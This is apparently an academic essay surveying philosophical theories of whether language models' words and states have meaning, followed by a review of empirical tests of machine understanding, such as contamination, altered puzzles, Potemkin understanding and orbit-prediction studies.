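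Thought experiments can still refute a claim that something must always be so, because one possible exception is enough. Strong AI, as Searle defined it, was the claim that any system running the right program must understand, because there is nothing more to understanding than that. A convincing case of a system that ran the program and understood nothing would refute it. But Searle distinguished this from the claim that a computer with the right program might, for all we know, be thinking. To settle whether a particular model understands, one has to find out how it works and decide what understanding requires.

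## Theories of meaning applied to trained networks

Searle and his critics disagreed about whether a program's symbols could mean anything, but they shared no account of how anything comes to have meaning. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly with animals and people in mind. These accounts differ on what a network would need for its states to have meaning, and so on whether training or design could provide it.

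### From symbols to vectors

Harnad used the example of a learner who has only a dictionary to show what was wrong with the AI programs of his day, which handled symbols by explicit rules. Some of those programs did connect words with things in a limited way. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from 1968, obeyed orders such as "Pick up a big red block" by moving virtual blocks in a simulation. Winograd had written the link between the word "red" and the red blocks into the program himself, and it applied only to blocks in the simulation.

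Harnad asked how symbols could mean something without a person to supply the meaning, a question known as the symbol grounding problem. He proposed tying some basic symbols to categories that a system learns through its senses, probably with the help of a neural network. A system that had learned "horse" and "stripes" this way could then learn "zebra" from a description.

A language model computes with vectors, the long lists of numbers that represent its tokens, rather than with the symbols of older AI systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad's symbol grounding problem still applies. Similar words have vectors that are close together, but this relates words only to other words, and a network could have all these relations without any of its states being about dogs or rain.

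Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish several things that researchers call "grounding". A network's representation of "dog" might be connected to dogs, to images of dogs, to other words such as "pet", to what a conversation partner means by "dog", or to a database of facts about dogs. Only a connection to dogs themselves, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call referential grounding, would solve the problem of how the representation came to be about the world. The others only link one representation to another.

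If they are right, giving a model a camera isn't enough. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its representation of football would be richly linked to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. But like a language model, the network would still be predicting the next item in a stream of data that came from other people's contact with the world. The recordings would differ from text only in degree, by containing far more information about the world.

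Having the same structure as something in the world is also not enough to give a network's states meaning. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, an early large language model, some colour words with their numerical codes, such as [255, 0, 0] for red, and asked for the codes of other colours. It did well, which suggests that its colour words stand in roughly the same relations as the colours. But matching structures are easy to find. If a network arranges red, orange and yellow in a row, the row matches the colours, but it also matches Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, or three houses on a street, so something else has to make it about colours. Words like "and" and "or" may be exceptions, because their meaning is entirely a matter of how they combine other expressions.

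### Selection and the frog's mistake

Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog to show that correlation alone, like that between smoke and fire, cannot account for error. The frog shoots out its tongue when a certain neural state occurs. Flies usually cause this state, but bees sometimes do. If a state is about whatever causes it, this one is about flies-or-bees, so a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake.

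Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others developed, hold that what a state is about also depends on its history. Frogs have the state that makes them snap at flies because it helped their ancestors catch them, so its function is to detect flies, just as a heart's function is to pump blood. A frog that snaps at a bee has therefore made a mistake. This standard comes from the frog's own ancestry and would apply even if nobody had ever watched a frog, which makes it a better source of original intentionality than the scale on a thermometer. But history alone may not settle whether the state is about flies, food or small dark moving things, because these nearly always went together in the ponds where frogs evolved.

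Learning can also select some internal states over others. In the final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world:

1. The state carries information about that thing, through some chain of causes.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information.

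They think text allows a model to meet the first condition. People write about the things they deal with, and the world affects even the order of their words. "Veni, vidi, vici", for instance, lists Caesar's arrival, inspection and victory in the order they happened. The model is connected to the world through other people, but most people who talk about enriched uranium are connected to it that way too.

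Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reply that people also have experience of the world, while language models get round the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded. They compare two sets of propositions for any situation *h* in which someone wants an answer. P_human(*h*) is what a well-informed person could conclude from reliable sources, and P_AI(*h*) is what a person would take the model's answer to say. The answer is sound if

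P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

meaning that it adds nothing the person couldn't have drawn from the sources. A model that repeats an error found in all the sources still counts as sound. This captures how far the model depends on what people have already worked out. It doesn't show that the model's own states lack content, because the analysis deliberately leaves out what happens inside the network and gives the job of interpretation to the user.

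The second condition is harder for a language model to meet. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin (2021) for the worry that predicting the next token is the wrong kind of task. If a web page says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, pretraining rewards a network for predicting this false sentence and would give a worse score to one that predicted the truth. The states that survive pretraining may therefore have the function of tracking only what people write.

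Knowing how things are often helps with prediction, since much of what people write is true. This knowledge is only a means to prediction, but catching flies was also only a means to reproduction for the ancestors of today's frogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains. A network that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track where the pieces are, because their position determines which moves are possible. A record of legal moves contains no falsehoods like the one on the web page about the Great Wall.

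Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns post-training, in which people rank the model's answers by standards such as truthfulness and helpfulness. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and further training adjusts the model so that the second network gives its answers high scores. The model then scores higher if it denies that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Training preserves the internal states that help the model answer such questions correctly, because those states carry information about the world. They argue that the states therefore acquire the function of carrying that information. The model needn't be very accurate for this to happen. Prey animals often flee from predators that aren't there, but their false alarms are still mistakes about predators.

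A prompt might even create such a function for the length of a conversation. In the colour experiment, the examples in the prompt gave GPT-3 a task it could succeed or fail at depending on the colours, although nobody changed its weights.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that teleosemantics is plausible because of cases like the frog's, where selection comes from the world. A frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry regardless of anyone's opinion. A model that gives a false answer gets a low score only if a rater disapproves, so Cojocariu argues that its connection with the world comes from the raters.

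This objection identifies a real weakness. True answers and answers that look true to raters usually coincide, as flies and small dark things do, so the training history may not determine which one was selected for. But developers also reward models without raters, when the programs they write pass automatic tests, and a faulty program crashes whether or not anyone believes it works. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models trained on a combination of images, the positions of the robot's joints and the results of its movements. Some of these models' states survive because they help the robot act successfully. For facts such as the date of a battle, however, training still has to use someone's text or judgement as a substitute for the facts themselves.

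The theory may also attribute content too freely. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the post, points out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their states guide successful behaviour. A defender could accept that a controller has states with very thin content, since the theory already allows this for frogs, but then it would be less impressive that a language model has such states too.

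*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding provides if it isn't evidence of understanding, and whether models might do just as well without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that grounded models understand language or have minds. On their account, a grounded model would have its own standard of error, which a believer or knower presumably needs. They also warn that the content of a model's states might be partly alien. A model could track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept, so its state for "dog" might not be about exactly what people call dogs.

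### A system with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman means nothing by his words, because he never learned them. Teleosemantics similarly implies that Swampman's thoughts are at first not about anything, because none of his brain states has a history of selection.

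The equivalent for AI would be a faulty computer that fills its memory with random numbers that happen to match a trained model's weights exactly. It would answer every question as the trained model does. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts that such an accidental duplicate would not be telling anyone truths. Many philosophers find such conclusions hard to believe, since they make aboutness depend on something that has no effect on what the system does now.

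Real models have a history in the relevant sense. Even when a company copies a model's weights onto thousands of machines, the copies exist because training shaped the original. The imagined case of a network without such a history matters more for what could count as evidence. If aboutness depends on history, we couldn't establish it by examining the finished network without knowing something about how the network came about. There would be another puzzle if an engineer somehow wrote the same weights by hand. The engineer could intend each state to track something, but the states would then get their meaning from the engineer, much as the scale on a thermometer gets its meaning from the maker.

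Cameron Buckner has proposed a forward-looking theory of content, in which a state's content depends on the agent's own ability to detect, through errors in its predictions, that it has represented the world wrongly. Swampman could therefore have thoughts about things if he could notice when those things surprised him. In AI, there would be more reason to attribute content to an agent that runs a program, notices an unexpected result and revises its plan than to a model that gives one answer and gets no feedback. Training could produce this ability, or designers could build some of it into the loop around the model, in which case it would be unclear whether the model or the whole agent had the content.

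### Words that come with a history

Someone who thinks Botticelli is a kind of pasta can still report that the people at the next table were talking about Botticelli. Saul Kripke used cases like this to argue that a name's reference depends on how the name was passed down rather than on what speakers know. Someone first gives a thing its name, others pick the name up, and each later speaker refers to the thing originally named. Hilary Putnam defended a similar view of words for natural kinds such as water.

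*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this to AI. It describes Luke, who has heard only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and a false one. Luke can still use "Peano" to refer to Peano, because he got the word from people whose use of it goes back to the man. A language model also got the word from such people, through its training text. The words in that text have what Mandelkern and Linzen call natural histories, which connect them to what they refer to, so they are more than bare strings of letters. If a model can count as part of a community that uses the words, its lack of experience needn't prevent it from referring.

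Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, objects that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would be just as fluent. This is correct, but a follower of Kripke can accept it, because nonsense words have no history connecting them to anything. A model that repeated them would be fluent but would refer to nothing.

Kripke's own account raises a more awkward problem. As Cappelen and Dever explain in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), he required each person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If someone hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark, the chain linking their use of the name to Napoleon breaks. It is not obvious that a language model can have the intention Kripke requires.

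Millière and Buckner describe two ways around Kripke's requirement that speakers intend to use a word with the reference it already has. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace this intention. Engineers build models to continue using words as they are used in the training text, and this secures the continuity that the intention was meant to provide. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to borrow a reference without the intention, since people sometimes refer involuntarily and young children use names competently.

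*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that training connects a model with these chains. It holds that internet posts merely supply data about which words follow which, and it compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in Kant, which someone could do without caring what Kant meant. The comparison is weak because the count discards everything about how Kant used the word, while training preserves enough for the model to go on using "Peano" much as people do. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which comes from its training text and not from any inspection of its network.

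Yet the essay concludes that chatbots' sentences can be true or false, because designers built the chatbots to give true answers. It compares these sentences to a bank's automatic message addressed to "Samuel", sent to an email account that a father and son of that name share. Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but the name refers to whichever of them filled in the form. A thermostat's display can likewise be true although the thermostat intends nothing. The designers supply the meaning in such cases, so it is clearly derived.

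Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use *n*-gram models to show how little this sort of meaning requires. These models choose each word by how often it followed the previous *n* − 1 words in some body of text. If *n* is 1,000, the model mostly copies long passages, and a copied sentence means what the original meant, just as a photocopied letter does. If *n* is 1, the model draws single words at random according to their frequency. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even these single words are copies of words that people used, so "Paris" may refer to Paris although the string around it is gibberish.

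If a program that picks words at random can refer to Paris, then reference of this kind is no evidence of understanding. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, therefore separates the meaning of words from the content of minds. Word meaning depends on an existing language, so a system could produce meaningful sentences even if none of its internal states were about anything. In Millière and Buckner's summary, Emma Borg similarly holds that a model's words have their usual meanings because it defers to the community of speakers, but that the model lacks original intentionality.

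Chains of use also don't explain how models can tell Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Rhee (2026) argues in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that reference is less like a hook between a word and a thing than like a pattern of abilities, including drawing distinctions, accepting corrections and returning to the same topic later. Human text contains traces of such patterns, which training can turn into numerical relations inside a network. Rhee calls the result derivative reference and denies that it amounts to human understanding.

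### Names that nobody has used before

Language models, unlike photocopiers, can apparently name things, which is a problem for the view that their words only inherit meaning from earlier use. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. Suppose a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and makes up a name for part of it. No earlier speaker used the name for that part, so there is no earlier use for the model to inherit the meaning from. The model seems to have introduced the name itself, which normally requires an intention to name something.

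Lederman and Mahowald respond that models may have such intentions, on the interpretationist ground that attributing them best explains what the models do. Pepp suggests a more primitive capacity to have a particular object in mind, which doesn't require full beliefs or intentions. A model might have it through the way it processes the picture it has just produced.

A sceptic could say instead that the user does the naming. The model prints a new word next to part of a drawing, the user takes the word as a name, and the chain starts there. This explanation works for a chatbot with an attentive reader, but less well for an agent that names a file or a variable, uses the name correctly for hours and finishes before anyone looks. Only the agent's own use could then connect the name to the file or variable. Deciding whether this use involves an intention or only a reliable habit requires evidence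 about the system rather than the history of its words.

### Meaning from relations among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that a theory of meaning shouldn't start from reference, because phrases like "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful even though no such thing exists. They favour conceptual-role semantics, on which a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts and its part in reasoning. Someone who has the concept "larger", for instance, can infer from "a whale is larger than a horse" and "a horse is larger than a cat" that a whale is larger than a cat. People reveal these relations when they write, so a model could learn them from text without encountering the things described.

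This makes training on text look more promising than any other theory does. It also means that designers could in principle supply meaning by writing the roles by hand, as AI researchers once tried to do with large collections of rules. The resulting concepts would have content because of how the system used them, not merely because the designers said so.

But the theory has difficulties that are older than language models. If every relation contributes to meaning, changing one belief changes the meaning of every concept. Learning that whales are mammals alters the roles of "whale", "mammal" and "fish", and through these the role of every other concept. Two people would then hardly ever mean the same thing by a word, and neither would two versions of a chatbot. Defenders usually reply that similar roles are good enough for communication, but they need a way to measure similarity that doesn't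 already assume which concepts match.

Millière and Buckner also report that Ned Block, who developed one version of the theory, wondered whether a concept's role *is* its content or only helps to determine it. A network of concepts could be coherent and still describe a world other than ours, as a fantasy novel can. Block's version therefore included links from perception into the network and from the network to action. A model that only reads and writes text has neither link in any ordinary sense. Agents that take in images and operate computers or robots come closer to meeting this requirement, so it is a poor reason to deny meaning to all present systems.

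A harder objection is that the model may have learned which sentences tend to appear after others without learning which conclusions follow from which premises. The two often coincide in text, but people also write bad arguments, and a common inference can be invalid. For conceptual-role theorists, the important evidence is therefore whether the model's processing distinguishes valid inferences from merely common ones in new cases.

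### Does output need a speaker's intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that chatbots' sentences lack even ordinary literal meanings. In one of their examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes that she means a sports bat, but most people would judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention helps determine what her words mean, even when her listeners naturally take them another way.

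In another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita says that Malik, who is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, is quite tall. Her remark is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-olds but false if she is comparing him with people in general. Meaning can also depend on the language being used: "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but footwear in Canadian English. Any string of letters could belong to endless possible languages, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only a speaker's intentions and other attitudes can fix which one is in use. They hold that language models have no such attitudes, and conclude that there is no fact about which bat a model means and that its output is, strictly speaking, meaningless.

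Followers of Kripke would answer that a model can defer to the community, but deference doesn't help much with an ambiguous word like "bat". When Sita repeats an overheard sentence without knowing which kind of bat it was about, her words mean whatever the original speaker meant. A model usually has no single speaker to defer to, since it learned the word from people who used it in both senses.

Something other than an intention might determine which meaning of "bat" a sentence uses. If a model has one internal state for the animal and another for the equipment, and the active state controls how its text continues, that state may settle which kind of bat the sentence is about. Researchers can look for such states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could object that these states are still not intentions to communicate, but their examples show only that something about the speaker has to select the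 meaning.

Their other premise, that models lack the relevant intentions, depends partly on the claim that text contains no information about what words stand for. The causal arguments above make this claim doubtful, though they don't show that any model has intentions. The conclusion is also hard to accept, because if a chatbot's biography of Peano has no meaning, the errors in it aren't false statements. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the outputs seem meaningful and people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from them, so the practical difference is smaller than you would expect from their title.

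### Does aboutness need consciousness?

Some philosophers, including Terence Horgan and John Tienson, think that all original intentionality comes from conscious experience, a view called phenomenal intentionality. Searle held a related view, that a state can be about something only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious.

One argument for grounding meaning in conscious experience is that causes and history don't seem to settle whether a frog's perception represents a fly, food or a small dark thing. Yet a person who consciously thinks about a fly seems to be thinking about a fly and nothing else. Defenders conclude that experience must settle what a thought is about when causes and history don't. They can also say that Swampman, who has no history, has thoughts from his first moment, as long as he is conscious.

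The main difficulty for this view is that much of the mind seems to be about things without being conscious. People still believe that Paris is in France when they are fast asleep, and cells in the visual system respond to edges that nobody notices. Defenders can say that the sleeper's belief gets its content from the conscious thoughts it would produce. This reply is harder to apply to the cells, and some defenders deny that the cells represent anything in the full sense.

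Krzanowski argues that consciousness wouldn't be enough for understanding. A person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them is conscious and acts on purpose, but the signs mean nothing to them. By analogy, a conscious language model might still not understand its own words. This is a good reason not to infer understanding from consciousness, but it doesn't refute phenomenal intentionality. The copier's experience is still about something, the shapes on the page, and Krzanowski claims only that consciousness is insufficient, not that it is unnecessary.

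If the view is right, teleosemantic and causal theorists have described something real about language models but mislabeled it. Training or design could produce original aboutness only by producing consciousness, and the view doesn't settle whether either can do that.

| Theory | What confers meaning | Can training supply it? | Can designers supply it? | Verdict on present models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
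| Teleosemantics | A history that selects states for carrying information about the world | Yes, where success depends on the facts and not only on the text | They can choose what training rewards, but a function they simply assign looks derived | Some states plausibly have content; the case is weaker where raters stand in for the facts |
| Causal-historical theories | A chain of use that leads back to the thing | Yes, through human text, unless each link needs an intention | Koch thinks design can replace the intention | Familiar words probably refer, in a derived way; newly coined names are harder to explain |
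| Conceptual-role semantics | A concept's place in reasoning, and for Block also its links with perception and action | Yes, if the model learns inferences and not just correlations | Yes in principle, by writing in the roles or adding senses and actions | Partial meaning is plausible, with a better case for agents that perceive and act |
| Communicative intentions | What the speaker intends to say | Only if it produces intentions | Only if they can build a system that has intentions | Meaningless, according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye |
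| Phenomenal intentionality | Conscious experience | Only if it produces consciousness | Only if they can build a conscious system | No original aboutness unless the models are conscious |

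## Tests of understanding by performance

Theories of meaning leave open many questions about any particular model, such as whether it can tell valid inferences from merely common ones. The obvious way to answer them is to give the model problems to solve. But a score only measures performance, how well the system did on that test. People who quote the score usually care about competence, the underlying ability that the test's designers hoped to reveal.

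Performance can overstate competence, as when a student has seen the exam paper in advance, but it can also understate it. Jean Piaget thought that infants younger than about nine months don't know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't look for a toy under a cloth. Many later psychologists think that younger infants do know this, but forget the toy or can't yet coordinate the movements needed to reach it. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a similar case with AI, in which Hu and Frank (2024) found that the probabilities some small language models gave to sentences reflected a grasp of grammar, but the models did badly when asked to judge which sentences were grammatical.

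### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for his arithmetic. He tapped out the answers with a hoof, even when his trainer was away, so simple fraud couldn't explain it. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions they couldn't answer themselves, and Hans failed. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression.

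Language models have their own ways of passing a test without the ability it is meant to measure. One is contamination, where the test questions, or very similar ones, appear in the training text. Psychologists have long used a few well-known stories to test whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs, and GPT-4 did as well as adults on them. Critics objected that it had probably read the stories. Keller and Eisenmann describe two attempts to avoid this problem by writing new stories. On one new set, GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds, and on the other it scored about ten percentage points below people. Contamination may have inflated the original result, but it can't explain all of it.

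Contamination is still a concern with recent models. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested open-weight models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on visual puzzles about simple concepts such as "above and below". The models averaged 54% on a set that had been public since 2023 and 31% on a newer one. They may have seen the older puzzles in training, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the newer puzzles might simply be harder.

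A model can also get the right answer by using shallow cues, features that happen to go with that answer. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 a puzzle. Mitchell's group gave o3 and two other models simpler puzzles of the same type and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

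The models received each grid as an array of numbers, with a digit for each colour, and some of their rules depended on the digits' numerical values. A rule like that can fit every example, but unlike a rule about shapes, it would fail if someone changed which digit stood for which colour.

### An item and its altered twin

This suggests a way to design better tests. Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis studied letter puzzles on which GPT-3 had rivalled people, such as this one:

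If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?

The usual answer is pqrt, because the last letter of pqrs moves one place along the alphabet. A model might get this right by working out the rule, or because its training text contained many similar puzzles. A tester can separate these explanations by changing the alphabet, for example by swapping t and x so that the letters after r run s, x, u, v, w, t, y, z. The correct answer is now pqrx, but a solver who falls back on the familiar alphabet will still answer pqrt. A matched control would ask only which letter follows s in the new alphabet. A solver who gets that wrong too is having trouble with the new alphabet rather than with analogies.

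Lewis and Mitchell reordered letters in some puzzles and replaced them with symbols in others. People did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the originals, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models in the study did substantially worse on the altered ones.

Altering a test item can change more than its author intended. In one false-belief story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person would expect chocolate. But Keller and Eisenmann report that many of these errors disappeared when Pi and colleagues spelled out that a person can see into a transparent bag. The model may have been able to keep track of beliefs but not to infer that the person could see the popcorn. That would still be a gap in its understanding, but not the one the test seemed to show.

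Defenders of AI point out that people also fail altered problems. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say two, although they know it was Noah's ark. In Peter Wason's card task, most people can't pick the cards that would test a rule about vowels and even numbers, but most succeed when a rule with the same logic is about who may drink alcohol. We don't conclude that these people can't reason, so we shouldn't conclude it about a model from one failure on an altered problem. However, this reply doesn't explain the models' results on the letter puzzles, because Lewis and Mitchell gave people the same puzzles, and people did hardly any worse on the altered versions.

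GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are also long out of date, so their failures are no reason to expect current models to fail. The altered puzzles have been on the web for years, so a pass on them now would not mean much either, and testers have to keep writing new ones.

### Learning from infants and animals

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should adapt the ones psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain what they are thinking and may solve a problem in a way that wouldn't occur to an adult. Mitchell set out six principles for such research in *AI Magazine* in 2026. Much of her advice is that researchers should be skeptical, including of their own favourite explanations.

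Her main example is a 2007 study in which infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. In some scenes a triangle pushed it up, and in others a square pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer helpers. In 2012 another group noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, infants preferred the square, and when it bounced in both places, they had no preference. The original study's first author responded with new experiments. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for helpers.

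Mitchell thinks this kind of argument by experiment is too rare in AI, where researchers often report only a score. She also wants them to study the errors behind the score. For example, one study found that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely string of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. One would expect this pattern from a system that learned by predicting text, and an average score would not show it.

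Her advice is good but hard to follow because AI develops so quickly. Infants changed little between 2007 and 2024, but a model may be obsolete before anyone publishes a second experiment on it. Some of the best-known evidence against machine understanding comes from models that few people still use.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue that exams designed for people may not work for AI. Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make that mistake both when defining a haiku and when writing one, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to expose it.

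They state this precisely. Let *X* be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* marks each string as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of questions such that, for every interpretation *f* that a person might have,

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

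A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept. If a model can misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would, it can answer every question in *S* correctly and still misunderstand the concept (*f* ≠ *f*\*). Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were only façades. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that don't fit it, and then recognises that they don't rhyme.

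"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time on each of two tasks, producing an example to given specifications and editing one. When asked whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

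*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people. It also criticises the study for having no human comparison group and for scaling the results in a way that makes the failures look worse. The criticism of the scaling goes too far, because the post halves all the failure rates in the main table, while Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only those for recognising examples. The lack of a comparison group is a real weakness, because the study shows that the models apply concepts much less well than they define them, but not that people lack a similar gap. Mancoridis and colleagues did try stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, but these predicted success on further questions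 only slightly better.

They also asked models to produce an example or non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so in under 2%. This suggests that the problem isn't a permanent feature of language models, but the evidence is mixed, because o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on a broader test in which models graded their own answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) has since proposed a larger set of similar paired tests.

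There seems to be no published repeat of the original study on late-2026 models. The nearest recent evidence is *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026), which took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a subtly false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. The researchers expected models to accept the true definitions and miss the errors. Instead, models such as GPT-5.2 caught most errors but also rejected many true definitions, sometimes inventing faults in them. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to do the opposite, noticing problems but accepting the definition anyway. This is poor judgement, but it may have more to do with how models respond to "Is this correct?" than with whether they know the terms.

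### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton could explain why they are, using a law that also applies to things other than orbits:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would get as far as Newton.

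Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already used something like Newton's law should have learned this easily, but this model's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best matched those predictions, they got nonsense such as *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and a different formula for each sample of solar systems. As a control, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search on its predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

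This design is based on the idea that a learner's existing assumptions affect what it infers from a little new data. In a simpler case, networks learned to predict the legal moves of a marker on a line of five squares, and their preferred move was always legal. Yet when Vafa and colleagues taught them something new about the squares from a few examples, the networks tended to confuse squares that allowed the same moves. They had learned what they needed to predict moves, but not in a form that carried over well to other tasks.

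Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the orbit network failed because of how it was set up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting vector, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. It never learned this well enough to find a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998), but with only two it encoded the force instead (*R*² about 0.999).

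A transformer can learn something like Newton's law from orbits alone, without being given the law, but the designers had to choose the right constraint. The network that saw more positions made better predictions, so selecting for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's account over Newton's. Liu and colleagues read the force off the network's activity but did not test, as Vafa and colleagues had, whether the network would use the force on a new task.

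Neither network was a language model. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models' guesses for the remaining forces were mostly poor. These models had read about Newton's law many times, so their failure was an inability to notice that it applied. That is a real limitation, but a narrower one than not understanding gravity. Nobody appears to have published the same test on late-2026 models.

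### Proofs that nobody had found

*Gödel Test* (September 2025) gave GPT-5 five new conjectures that its authors considered easy. GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs of three, mostly by closely following the structure of existing proofs. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been among the main open problems in theoretical computer science for more than twenty years.

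The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of *k* labels, and each constraint links two variables so that the label of one fixes the label of the other. It states that for any small ε > 0 there is a *k* for which it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from those where no labelling satisfies more than a fraction ε. (A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.) It follows that improving even slightly on the standard approximations is NP-hard for many practical optimisation problems. As Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

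This is much stronger evidence than an exam score. The proof of the conjecture has a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so its correctness doesn't depend on anyone's impression of it. Contamination can't explain the result, because there was no existing proof to memorise. It also passes the test Pfungst used on Clever Hans, because nobody who asked the question knew the answer.

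A proof also differs from most test answers because it includes the reasons. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on logic problems in which a statement was sometimes unprovable because one fact was missing. In one set of 84 correct verdicts of "not provable", the model's explanation named the missing fact only 34 times. In 21 cases it named a provable fact instead, and in most of the others the explanation was vague or missing. Grading only the verdicts would have missed these faults, whereas Lean would have rejected a proof with a bad reason in it.

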